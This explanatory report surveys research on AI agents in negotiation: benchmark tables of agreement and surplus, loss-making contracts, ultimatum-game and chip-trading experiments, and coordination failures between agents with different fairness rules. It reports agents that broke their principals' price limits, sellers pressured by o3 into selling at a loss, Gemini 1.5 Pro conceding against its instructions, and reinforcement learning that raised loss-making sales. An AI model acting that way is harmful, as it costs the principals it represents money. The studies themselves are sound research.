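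They also tested simple rules in which each offer concedes a fixed percentage of the distance left to the agent's limit. A seller with a limit of 50 that opened at 100 and followed the 30 per cent rule would ask for 85 next, then 74.5, then about 67. The table compares these rules with some of the models. An agent's share of surplus is its gain divided by the distance between the two limits, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

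| Agent | Agreement when a deal was possible | Average share of surplus | Average share in signed deals | Agreement when no deal was possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 | 0.699 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 | 0.721 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 | 0.611 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 0.604 | 0.614 | 0.17% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 | 0.523 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 | 0.363 | 0% |
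| Rule conceding 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0% |
| Rule conceding 1% | 92.2% | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0% |

The 30 per cent rule reached a deal slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.6 and was marginally more efficient. But it took a little over half as much surplus, so Claude was far better for the principal. That gap doesn't affect efficiency, because the price only divides the surplus.

Fairness gives another ranking. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, made by the Chinese company ByteDance, had the highest agreement rate of the 13 models and kept 52 per cent of the surplus in its deals, the closest of all to an even split. Yet it came last but one in the surplus it won for its principal. (An average near one half doesn't prove that each deal was even, since generous and greedy deals can cancel out.)

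The high agreement rates don't contradict the theorem, because the program isn't designed to maximise its own gain. Its rules move its price towards its limit and give it some chance of accepting any offer within that limit. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't justify GPT-4o-mini's failure to reach nearly half of the possible deals. Even the rule that concedes least, only 1 per cent at a time, closed 92.2 per cent of them.

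The models signed only one deal when they should have refused, and Qwen3.6-Plus was the model that signed it. Eleven of the models also negotiated in episodes based on real Amazon prices, and none of them made this mistake there.

Critical violations were a little more common. Zhang and colleagues counted an episode as a critical violation if the agent offered or accepted a price beyond its own limit, proposed a price outside the permitted range or made an invalid move. Seven models had none. The highest rates were 2.06 per cent for Qwen3.6-Plus, 1.50 per cent for Grok 4.20 and 1.33 per cent for GLM-5.1. Because these rates include other mistakes, they are upper bounds on how often agents broke their own limits.

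In episodes where no deal was possible, GLM-5.1 sometimes broke its limit but never reached a deal. An agent can make an offer that would lose money and avoid the loss because the other side rejects it. Counting only signed deals misses such errors.

The test also makes it easy to refuse a bad deal. It shows each agent its limit as a number and, when there is an offer, how much the agent would gain or lose by accepting. The program never goes beyond its own limit, so a deal that should not happen can happen only if the tested agent breaks its own limit.

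### Contracts whose value the agent must work out

Agents were much worse at refusing bad deals in the catering negotiations run by Sajja and colleagues. They agreed in 98.1 per cent of the negotiations, but 15.1 per cent of the signed contracts, or about 24 out of 159, left at least one party worse off than no contract would have. Without a contract, the caterer would have kept its starting money, and the customer could have bought the dishes it needed elsewhere for what they were worth to it.

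The losses were concentrated in the least predictable settings. In one of them, a contract can look profitable when it isn't. The customer values a tomato soup at $3, and the caterer pays either $2 or $3 for the tomato in it, with equal probability. But the caterer pays for every tomato it orders, even if some never arrive. An order of six brings three, four, five or six tomatoes, each equally likely, for an average of 4.5. At the average price of $2.50, the order costs $15, so each tomato that arrives costs about $3.33.

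The soup therefore costs more to make than the customer thinks it is worth. The customer needs at least one of each dish in every delivery, so the caterer has to recover the loss from the other dishes. This is possible because the ingredients for a pizza cost about $8 by the same calculation, and the customer values a pizza at $12. But the agents also have to allow for spoiled stock and payments that arrive over several weeks.

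Only the caterer knows the odds of high prices, lost deliveries and spoilage. Even so, just 69.0 to 88.7 per cent of the caterers' proposals were feasible, depending on the model, compared with 96.5 to 99.3 per cent of the customers'. Agents in both roles often passed over a good proposal and later signed a worse one.

Unlike in the example of 90 and 100, a good deal existed in these negotiations. Even in the least predictable settings, the simple program that outperformed the models found contracts that benefited both sides, without access to the other side's private information. The best response to a bad proposal was therefore to make a better one, and refusing was second best.

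Agents signed many bad contracts here but almost none in TERMS-Bench. A likely reason is that here they had to work out for themselves what an 11-week contract was worth, while TERMS-Bench showed them their gain or loss from each offer. Both negotiators here were also language models, so either could make the mistake. Weak models are a less likely explanation, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are newer than the Claude and GPT models in TERMS-Bench. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so this explanation is an inference.

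Zhang and colleagues found further support for this in a test that placed the price negotiation inside a small business, where a merchant's profit also depended on the resale price, the cost of filling an order, fixed overheads and the number of units. GPT-4o-mini, which had committed no violations in the main test, lost money on 32.6 per cent of the deals it closed. It was also too cautious, walking away from 66 per cent of the negotiations. It missed 80 per cent of the profit it could have made, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29 per cent.

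The supply-chain negotiations of Liang and Xu, in which agents calculated their profit from formulas in their instructions, lie between these extremes. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the companies' best models. The leading models in the catering study, which had no such formula, did not avoid losses altogether.

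### Sellers who gave in to a stubborn buyer

Knowing its limit doesn't always protect an agent from pressure. Bergemann and colleagues had five older models, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, negotiate prices for second-hand and retail goods with each other and with copies of themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over 400 goods for which a deal was possible and 200 for which it wasn't, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

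The instructions stated each agent's limit, prohibited deals at a loss and required the agent to calculate its gain before acting. When a deal was possible, agents broke their limits less than 1 per cent of the time. When no deal was possible, buyers broke their limits in at most 0.40 per cent of cases, but sellers did in up to 2.30 per cent, depending on the model.

The average covers large differences between opponents. When o3 was the buyer and no price fell within both sides' limits, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 per cent of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent, and a copy of o3 in none. o3 almost never exceeded its own limit as a buyer, so the losses fell on the seller's principal. TERMS-Bench might not reveal this weakness, because its program can use hostile language but follows fixed rules and can't search for arguments that work on a particular opponent.

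o3 had both the highest agreement rate and the largest share of the surplus, as buyer and as seller, so its tough bargaining did not lead to more failed negotiations. When selling, it opened at about three times its limit on average, then conceded quickly enough to reach a deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer, yet it had the lowest agreement rate among buyers, 86.4 per cent, and took only 24.3 per cent of the surplus in its deals.

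The next table compares the four studies. The rates in its last column have different denominators, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact differences between them.

| Study | What an agent knew about its own payoff | Opponent | Deals that lost money for a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | its limit, and its gain or loss from each offer | program | at most 1 in 600 cases where no deal was possible |
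| Bergemann and colleagues | its limit and a formula for its gain | language model | by sellers, 0 to 2.3% of cases where no deal was possible |
| Liang and Xu | formulas for its profit | language model | 19.2% of negotiations for the weakest models, 0% for the best |
| Sajja and colleagues | its own values or costs, but not the worth of a contract | language model | 15.1% of signed contracts |

### Training that rewards closing a deal

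Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models, the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They were then trained against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what earned high rewards.

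Part of the reward was for using the negotiating software correctly and bargaining consistently. For example, an agent lost points for accepting a worse offer than one it had already rejected. The rest depended on the outcome. A profitable deal earned the agent's share of the surplus, between 0 and 1, while no deal earned 0.

A deal at a loss also earned 0. A seller with a limit of 100 that sold for 85 would cost its principal 15 but earn the same outcome reward as a seller that refused. Closing a deal therefore never reduced the agent's outcome reward, and could increase it whenever a profitable deal was possible.

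Imitation had made the models more selective. When no mutually profitable deal was possible, the smaller model, acting as a seller, originally sold at a loss to GPT-4.1 in 4.0 per cent of negotiations. Imitation reduced this to 0.5 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it back to 4.0 per cent. Against o3-mini, which the model had not faced in training, the rate fell from 4.0 to 0.25 per cent after imitation, then rose to 6.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 400 negotiations, so the last rise was from 1 loss-making sale to 26.

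The larger model sold at a loss in at most 0.25 per cent of such cases, before or after either stage, so the reward evidently doesn't harm every model in this way. With only two models, the experiment can't show whether the difference came from size or from something in their original training.

Selectivity also made the larger model miss possible deals. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, it had originally closed 97.3 per cent of them. After imitation it closed only 49.3 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised this to 99.0 per cent. The theorem can't explain the deals missed after imitation, because the same model had closed nearly all of them before with the same information.

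After the recovery, the model bargained about as well as it had before any training, keeping 40.2 per cent of the surplus in its deals compared with 39.4 per cent originally. Imitation had raised the share across both models and both roles, but reinforcement learning then reversed the gains.

Bergemann and colleagues suggest an explicit penalty for deals beyond the agent's limit, though they haven't tested it. In the example above, a reward of −15 for selling at 85 would make refusing the better choice. The penalty would not by itself teach an agent to hold out for a good price, since accepting a tiny gain would still earn more than walking away.

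### Good deals that come too late

Agents may reach a deal that benefits both sides but take so long that much of its value disappears. If each additional round of bargaining destroys a tenth of the remaining surplus, a contract that yields a surplus of 100 in the first round yields 90 in the second and 81 in the third. Both sides would prefer to have signed the same contract at the start, so the delay is inefficient, even though the agents avoid conflict and the agreement rate is still 100 per cent.

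As with failed negotiations, private information can justify some delay. Waiting hurts a buyer less if it really has little to gain from a deal than if it is only pretending, so a delay can convince a seller when words can't. As a benchmark for reasonable delay, Liang and Xu calculated that perfectly rational parties with the same information would need 1.25 rounds on average. The AI agents took 2.98.

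The agents lost between 21 and 34 per cent of the largest possible surplus by waiting, depending on how quickly its value was supposed to shrink. Private information explains little of this loss, because rational parties would usually have agreed in the first round.

Faster agreement isn't always better. The least capable models settled after an average of 2.75 rounds and created 91.0 per cent of the possible surplus, while the companies' best models took 3.25 rounds and created 98.9 per cent. On these averages, the extra half-round would cancel out the gain only if each round destroyed roughly 15 per cent of the surplus. The stronger models seem to have used the time to reject poor proposals and look for better ones.

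How much value is lost to delay depends on the business. Liang and Xu describe their shrinking surplus as a stress test, not an estimate of what time is worth to companies. Two AI agents can exchange several offers in the time a person needs to read one, so a few more rounds may lose almost no value. When their instructions didn't mention shrinking value, the agents bargained for longer.

The patience stated in the instructions also affected how the surplus was divided. It accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that Liang and Xu's design produced, far more than the models' capability, the expected demand or who made the first offer. A company can tell its agent to bargain as if time hardly mattered, even if every day of delay costs the company money. If this prolongs the negotiation, the company may win a larger share of a smaller surplus.

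## Refused offers in the ultimatum game and in a trading experiment

A negotiator loses nothing by refusing a deal that would lose money, but people also refuse profitable deals because they find the terms unfair. Economists study such refusals with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. Each gets the proposed share if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise.

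Suppose the sum is 100 and the proposer offers 20. Accepting gives the proposer 80 and the responder 20, while refusing gives both 0, so accepting is a Pareto improvement on refusing. The same is true of any other offer above zero. Every division of the 100 is efficient, even 99 to 1. Only a refusal can make the outcome inefficient, as Güth and Kocher (2013) note in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*.

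The agreement rate therefore measures efficiency perfectly in this game, unlike in AgenticPay, but it still can't distinguish a 99-to-1 split from a 50-50 split.

A refusal here counts as no deal, because both players leave with what they brought. The responder may also refuse as a punishment, giving up 20 to deprive the proposer of 80.

### What people offer and refuse

A responder who cares only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a selfish proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) tested this prediction with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk's lecture notes *Bargaining experiments* give the main results. The average offer was 37 per cent of the sum, and 7 of the 21 proposers offered half. When the players came back a week later, the average fell to 32 per cent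 and only two proposers offered half. Over both weeks, responders refused 8 of the 42 offers, or 19 per cent, and gave up money in seven of those refusals.

In later experiments, proposers have typically offered 40 to 50 per cent, and responders have nearly always accepted. Güth and Kocher report that acceptance quickly approaches zero for offers below 20 per cent, while Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, put the refusal rate for such offers at 40 to 60 per cent in industrial societies. Even on the second estimate, a low offer is a bad bet for the proposer. If half of responders refuse an offer of 15 out of 100, the proposer earns 42.5 on average, compared with 60 from an offer of 40 that everyone accepts.

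Small stakes don't seem to explain the refusals. Falk describes an experiment in Indonesia with sums of up to $100, about 15 per cent of the country's annual output per person at the time. Responders refused about as readily as they did with smaller sums. When researchers elsewhere had people divide $100, some responders turned down as much as $30.

Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with sums worth one or two days' wages. Average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent of the sum, a much wider range than among university students in different countries. The table shows five of the groups.

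| Group | Average offer | Refused offers |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| Hadza, small camp, Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 (28%) |
| Tsimané, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |

Each refusal destroys the whole sum, so the refusal rate is roughly the share of the money that the players lost. The Machiguenga lost about 5 per cent and the Gnau about 40 per cent. The Machiguenga were therefore far more efficient, although their proposers kept more for themselves.

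The Aché lost nothing to refusals and made the most equal offers in the table. Among their proposers, 94 per cent offered more than 40 per cent of the sum, and responders accepted even the few low offers, so proposers apparently didn't need the threat of refusal to share so equally. Henrich and colleagues connect this to Aché hunters' custom of leaving their catch at the edge of the camp for others to share out. In every group for which the researchers could make the estimate, except the Hadza, proposers offered more on average than would have maximised their own income.

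People sometimes refuse offers for reasons other than anger at a small share. The Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half about as often as low ones. In these societies, accepting a large gift creates a duty to repay it and puts the receiver in a subordinate position.

### How a refusal threshold changes the split

Suppose a responder refuses any offer below some threshold, and a selfish proposer offers the least it thinks the responder will accept. The result depends on both the threshold and the proposer's guess about it.

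| Responder's actual threshold | Proposer's guess | Offer | Payoffs (proposer, responder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (99, 1) |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | (70, 30) |
| 30 | 40 | 40 | (60, 40) |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | (0, 0) |

When the proposer knows the lowest offer the responder will accept, raising that threshold from 1 to 30 makes the split more equal. The proposer offers 30 because the responder would refuse anything lower, so no offer is actually refused. The total stays at 100, while the smaller gain rises from 1 to 30 and the Nash product (the two gains multiplied together) rises from 99 to 2,100.

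In an experiment that Falk describes, the economists Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick removed this threat by letting proposers keep their share even if the responder refused, so a refusal hurt only the responder. In the last five rounds, every proposer made the offer that the theory of selfish players predicts. Offers in the ordinary ultimatum game remained much higher. Unlike the Aché, the proposers in the ordinary game must have been generous more from fear of refusal than from goodwill.

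A responder's threat to refuse a low offer works only if the proposer believes it. Once the proposer has offered 1, a responder who cares only about money does better to take it. Anger at unfair treatment can make the threat believable, because an angry responder may refuse even though that means getting nothing.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt that allows for such feelings. If the proposer offers y out of 100 and y is less than half, the responder's satisfaction from accepting is:

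- satisfaction = y − α × (100 − 2y)

The term in brackets is the difference between the two shares, and α measures how much the responder minds getting the smaller share. Refusing gives a satisfaction of 0, so the responder accepts only if y is at least 100α / (1 + 2α). With α = 0.75, the threshold is 30. A larger α raises the threshold towards 50, but never above it.

Whether a refusal is inefficient therefore depends on whether payoffs measure money or satisfaction. With α = 0.75, accepting an offer of 20 would give the responder a satisfaction of 20 − 0.75 × 60 = −25. The responder would be richer but less satisfied than after refusing, so accepting isn't a Pareto improvement in satisfaction. An equal split would still have been better for both players than a refusal, so the round ended inefficiently even by this measure. Only the proposer could have prevented that, by making a better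 offer.

The formula leaves out the proposer's intentions, which also matter. In *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) report that responders are more likely to accept a 9 to 1 split if it results from chance or if the rules force the proposer to make unfair offers. The inequality is the same in each case, so people who refuse a split the proposer chose must partly be punishing that choice.

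### When the proposer misjudges the threshold

The last two rows of the table above show the danger of this kind of enforcement. If the proposer underestimates the smallest offer the responder will accept, both players get nothing, whereas overestimating it only means giving away more than necessary.

A proposer can also lose money without making a mistake. Suppose it has 100 to split, and four responders in five refuse anything below 30, while the fifth refuses anything below 50. The proposer can't tell which kind it faces. An offer of 50 is always accepted and earns it 50. An offer of 30 earns it 70 in four cases out of five, for an average of 56, so a selfish proposer offers 30. Responders then receive 24 on average, and a fifth of the money is lost to refusals.

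If proposers knew each responder's threshold, they would offer 30 to the first kind and 50 to the second. Proposers would then average 66 and responders 34, a gain of 10 each. Announcing a threshold may not solve the problem, because a responder who would accept 30 has a reason to demand 50, just as a buyer has a reason to understate its price limit.

Fairness is harder to enforce when the players have to work out whether an offer is fair. In a second game that Güth and colleagues tested, the proposer divided 5 black and 9 white chips into two piles, and the responder chose one. Black chips were worth 2 each to both players, while white chips were worth 2 each to the proposer and 1 to the responder. If the proposer separates the colours, the responder can take the black pile, which gives the proposer 18 and the responder 10, or the white pile, which gives the proposer 10 and the responder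 9.

In this game, the responder can punish the proposer by giving up only 1 to reduce the proposer's payoff by 8. Yet the theory of selfish players predicted behaviour much better here than in the ultimatum game. Van Damme and colleagues suggest that one reason is that players have to calculate before they can see that the outcome is unfair. The same difficulty might weaken the enforcement of fairness in contracts with many terms, where a negotiator could accept a small share of the surplus without noticing.

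### Language models as proposers and responders

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) summarises several experiments in which language models also refused low offers in the ultimatum game, unless they were instructed to act purely as rational maximisers. How closely their behaviour resembled people's depended on the model and the wording of the prompt.

An instruction to maximise can therefore work against the principal. An agent that follows it literally will accept any offer above zero. If the other side knows this, it can offer 1 where it would have offered 30 to an agent that refuses anything less than 30. Accepting 1 is the agent's best response to that offer, but its principal gets 29 less than it could have. The instruction would do no harm if the agent applied it to the whole negotiation and could convince the other side beforehand that it would refuse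 a low offer.

The models' refusals may have little to do with a stable sense of fairness. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered models towards sadness or disgust, then had them accept or refuse offers. Most refused more often than in a neutral state, as people do in similar experiments. The paper notes that the models could have learned this pattern in training, since the ultimatum game is so widely studied that their training data probably describes how emotions affect it. A model could then reproduce the human result without being disposed to behave that way in an actual negotiation.

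A tester can ask a model for its threshold directly. One prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) requires the responder to name the smallest amount out of $100 that it would accept. This produces a single number, whereas an answer of "accept" or "reject" shows only whether one offer was high enough. Neither method shows whether the model would keep to its threshold against a persuasive opponent, and the sellers who gave in to o3 suggest that some would not.

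### Three kinds of traders in the same game

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, invented a new game to avoid the problem of using a familiar one. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value for each other colour, from 10 cents to $1. The players take turns proposing to trade some chips of one colour for some of another, for nine turns in total. The other two decide at the same time whether to accept, and if both do, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade.

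Players lose much less from a refused offer in the trading experiment than in the ultimatum game. They keep their chips and can trade them later, so they lose one turn out of nine.

The researchers recruited 216 people to play in groups of three and paid them the value they gained. Each group played two games. The researchers then repeated all 144 games with the same starting conditions, once with groups of language models and once with groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that estimates the probability of each possible value of the other players' chips and revises these estimates after each acceptance or refusal. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself and accepts any trade that benefits it.

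The table's first three numeric columns give the total gain as a share of the largest total that would leave no player worse off. The last two describe the trades players accepted in the three-colour game.

| Group | Total, two colours | Total, three colours | Total, four colours | Proposer's average gain | Chips given per chip received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.73 | $3.17 | 0.94 |
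| People | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.54 | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | $0.33 | 1.39 |

The Bayesian agents created the most value, although their lead over people in the two-colour game was small enough to be due to chance. They asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused. The language models offered up to five chips for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. People mostly offered about as many chips as they requested, and their offers were refused less often than the Bayesian agents' but apparently more often than the language models'.

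Gemini 1.5 Pro conceded so much in the two-colour game that it lost an average of 31 cents on its accepted proposals, even though its instructions were to propose only trades from which it would gain.

### Why the most refused traders created the most value

Frequent refusals can accompany a high total. Suppose a proposer values red chips at 90 cents and wants to buy some with green ones. It doesn't know what red chips are worth to the other two players, and any value from 10 cents to $1 is equally likely. Each of them accepts if the trade benefits them. The table compares three proposals, counting a refusal by both players as a gain of zero.

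| Proposal | Chance that both refuse | Proposer's gain if someone accepts | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 green for 2 red | 8% | $0.30 | $0.88 |
| 8 green for 10 red | 44% | $5.00 | $3.61 |
| 10 green for 10 red | 31% | $4.00 | $4.15 |

The other players rarely refuse the first proposal, which resembles GPT-4o's trades, but it moves only two red chips to the player who values them more. They refuse the second, which resembles the Bayesian agents' trades, more than five times as often. It still creates about four times as much value on average because it moves ten chips.

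A large trade on equal terms would bring fewer refusals and a slightly higher total gain than the second proposal, so the harsh terms aren't what makes that proposal valuable. The proposer's own expected gain is almost the same in both cases, at about $2.78. The Bayesian agents did well because they found large, worthwhile trades, and many refusals were a side effect of bargaining hard over them. Rewarding agents for a high refusal rate would therefore be the same mistake as rewarding them for a low one.

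Refusals among Bayesian agents also had nothing to do with fairness. These agents accepted any trade that benefited them and that they had the chips for, so their refusals, unlike those in the ultimatum game, never gave up a gain. The other players could also use a refusal to rule out any chip values at which the agent would have accepted.

A player that accepts every good offer can miss a better one later. In one game that Qian and colleagues describe, a player valued blue chips at 30 cents and red ones at 10 cents. It gave nine red chips for nine blue ones, a gain of $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue chips for ten red ones, which would have gained the first player $2.00, but it had only one red chip left. The language models often missed better trades because they committed their chips early.

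### Similar totals from different bargaining

The differences between the totals GPT-4o and people achieved were small enough to be due to chance. But in the three-colour game, people gained an average of $1.21 from each accepted proposal, nearly three times as much as GPT-4o. The totals don't show this difference because giving up too many green chips, like paying a higher price, only moves value from one player to the other.

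Since every player in a group was the same kind of trader and each made three proposals, a player who offered generous terms on one turn could receive them on another. Likewise, a Bayesian agent that drove a hard bargain could face one later. If a copy of GPT-4o faced a Bayesian agent instead, its opponent wouldn't return its concessions. The total might still look respectable while GPT-4o's principal did badly. Qian and colleagues warn about this kind of exploitation, but they didn't mix the populations, so the experiment can't show how large the loss would be.

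The Bayesian agents might also do worse against people. Their strategy assumes that others accept any trade that benefits them, but many people in the ultimatum game refuse such offers. A person might refuse a beneficial trade because it seemed greedy, and the agent would wrongly conclude that the person valued the chips differently. Qian and colleagues also wrote the program specifically for this game, whereas the language models played it with little preparation.

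People's habit of trading chips one for one is consistent with fairness, and some participants said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. But equal numbers of chips don't guarantee equal gains. If both players value green chips at 50 cents, but one values red chips at 90 cents and the other at 45, trading a green chip for a red one gains the first player 40 cents and the second only 5. The players couldn't see each other's values, so equal numbers may have been the closest thing to fairness they could check. Qian and colleagues suggest that the habit may also have saved effort, since participants reported working about as hard with four colours as with two.

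An even exchange may create little value. About 90 per cent of the proposals from two smaller and newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, swapped a single chip for a single chip of another colour. They rarely proposed a trade that would lose money, but the trades were so small that the models created much less value than GPT-4o or the human players.

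## Fair-minded agents that fail to agree on what is fair

Unlike the players in the trading experiment, negotiators sometimes know each other's payoffs. They can still disagree about what is fair, because reasonable rules for dividing a gain may recommend different deals. If each holds out for the deal its own rule recommends, both can end up with nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this problem normative disagreement.

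Their main example is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, each gets 0.

### Three fair answers to one game

The players could also choose the concert by tossing a coin that both can see. On average, player 1 would then get 3 and player 2 would get 1.5. Because a mismatch gives both players 0, each payoff in the table is also the player's gain over the disagreement payoff.

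| Outcome | Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Total | Smaller gain | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | (4, 1) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared coin toss | (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Mismatch | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utilitarian rule picks Bach, and the egalitarian rule picks Stravinsky. The Nash rule gives the two concerts equal scores and the coin toss a higher one, so it picks the toss. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also picks the toss, because the most player 1 could gain is twice the most player 2 could gain, and the toss gives them gains in that same proportion. All three outcomes are efficient, so efficiency can't determine which one to choose.

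Suppose one company trains an agent to follow the utilitarian rule and another trains one to follow the egalitarian rule. If the utilitarian agent is player 1, it chooses Bach while the egalitarian agent chooses Stravinsky, and both get 0.

The agents also fail if they swap places, so that each company's rule favours the other company. An egalitarian player 1 then chooses Stravinsky, although it would earn more from Bach. A utilitarian player 2 chooses Bach, although it would earn more from Stravinsky, so they again end at (0, 0).

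A tester who examined either agent alone would find a sincere commitment to an impartial rule and miss the failure, which appears only when the two meet. Both rules rank a mismatch below either concert. The egalitarian agent would raise the smaller gain from 0 to 1 by going along with Bach, and the utilitarian agent would raise the total from 0 to 4 by going along with Stravinsky. Neither will do so if it was trained only to play its part in the outcome its rule ranks best.

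### Why symmetric games are easier

In the ordinary version of the game, the payoffs are (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky. This version is symmetric, meaning that for every available pair of payoffs, the reversed pair is also available.

A shared coin toss now gives each player 2.5 on average. The utilitarian total is 5 with or without the toss, but the toss raises the egalitarian score, which is the smaller gain, from 2 to 2.5, and the Nash product from 6 to 6.25. Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial welfare function recommends the toss here. An impartial function gives the same score when the players swap places, so it scores the two concerts equally.

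The asymmetric game has no (1, 4) outcome to mirror (4, 1). The two concerts differ in more than whom they favour, since one creates more value and the other divides it more evenly. Impartial rules can give different weights to value and evenness.

Symmetry removes the disagreement about fairness, but the players still need a coin that both can see. If each tosses a separate coin, they match only half the time and get 1.25 each on average. They get slightly less, 1.2 each, in the equilibrium where each player picks its favourite with probability three-fifths.

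### Experiments with separately trained agents

In 2021 Stastny and colleagues tested two learning algorithms that other researchers had designed to produce cooperation. In the first, LOLA, each agent takes account of how its own behaviour will affect what the other agent learns. The second was a variant of approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). An amTFT agent learns one way of playing that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes the opponent, and it switches to the second when it detects that the opponent isn't cooperating.

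The researchers compared self-play, in which agents that trained together play each other, with cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play each other. Cross-play is closer to what would happen if two companies each trained a negotiator and the negotiators then met.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one outcome counts as cooperation, agents typically cooperated in cross-play too. In the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, LOLA agents that trained together learned to choose the same concert, but some pairs settled on one concert and some on the other, so agents from different pairs often failed to match. Separately trained amTFT agents lost a little if they had the same welfare function and a great deal if one maximised total payoff and the other also penalised inequality.

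In a second game, such a disagreement can turn into a fight. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid and collect coins. They can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, while only the agent of the same colour can take a "disagreement coin". Always collecting cooperation coins gives the largest total, but one agent benefits more from them. A rule that takes inequality into account therefore lets the disadvantaged agent occasionally take a disagreement coin.

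Some amTFT agents mistook such behaviour for defection and punished it. In the concert game, the agents had only failed to match, which counts as no deal. Here the outcome counts as conflict, because the agents reduced each other's payoffs in response to moves that followed an impartial rule.

### Language models in matching games

Later experiments have tested whether language models can coordinate when they prefer different outcomes. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, of which 141 have the structure of Bach or Stravinsky. Fifteen models each played both sides without communicating. The two sides made matching choices in only 47 per cent of these 141 scenarios, about as often as if they had chosen at random. Rates ranged from 23 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 68 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

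Cobben and colleagues deliberately used symmetric games, and in every scenario of this type the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash functions selected the same outcomes. These failures therefore don't show that the models disagreed about fairness. The models struggled to choose the same one of two equally defensible options. Pairing different models reduced scores by an average of 6 percentage points across all games.

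The researchers also told models that a trusted mediator would privately recommend an action to each player and coordinate the two recommendations, which serves the same purpose as the shared coin. Across all the games, this raised the share of outcomes with the highest total by 31 percentage points, more than any other measure they tried.

Newer models have done better in some tests. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that the other player was a copy of itself. Scores range from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the payoff the players could expect in the worst symmetric equilibrium. When the players preferred different matches, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 0.5 to 0.6, while the small model Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that identical reasoning helps when there is one obvious choice but can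 hurt otherwise. For example, two copies that each choose their own favourite never match.

Predicting the other player's move isn't always enough to coordinate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method by Akata and colleagues that has a model predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, because models may understand an opponent without acting on that understanding. But if both players predict that the other will insist and both give way, each goes to the concert the other prefers, and they still end up apart.

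A shared rule of thumb would prevent such mismatches, but it can lower the joint result. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents with different projects negotiated over shared resources. In 12.5 per cent of rounds, both asked for the same amount, avoiding a dispute about fairness by not discussing what each needed. Nearly half of those rounds ended with a worse joint result than was possible, because the projects needed different amounts.

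### Agents that can change their rule

Stastny and colleagues' own remedy was to give an agent several acceptable rules. They call such agents norm-adaptive. Their version of amTFT works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a set of welfare functions and picks one, either at random or by preference.
2. It plays its part in the outcome that this function recommends.
3. If the opponent seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again from its set.
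4. If the opponent seems to be defecting, the agent punishes it.

The agent checks whether its opponent is following a different fairness rule before it punishes, so it no longer treats a fair-minded opponent as a cheat. In the repeated concert game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of rules had none in common.

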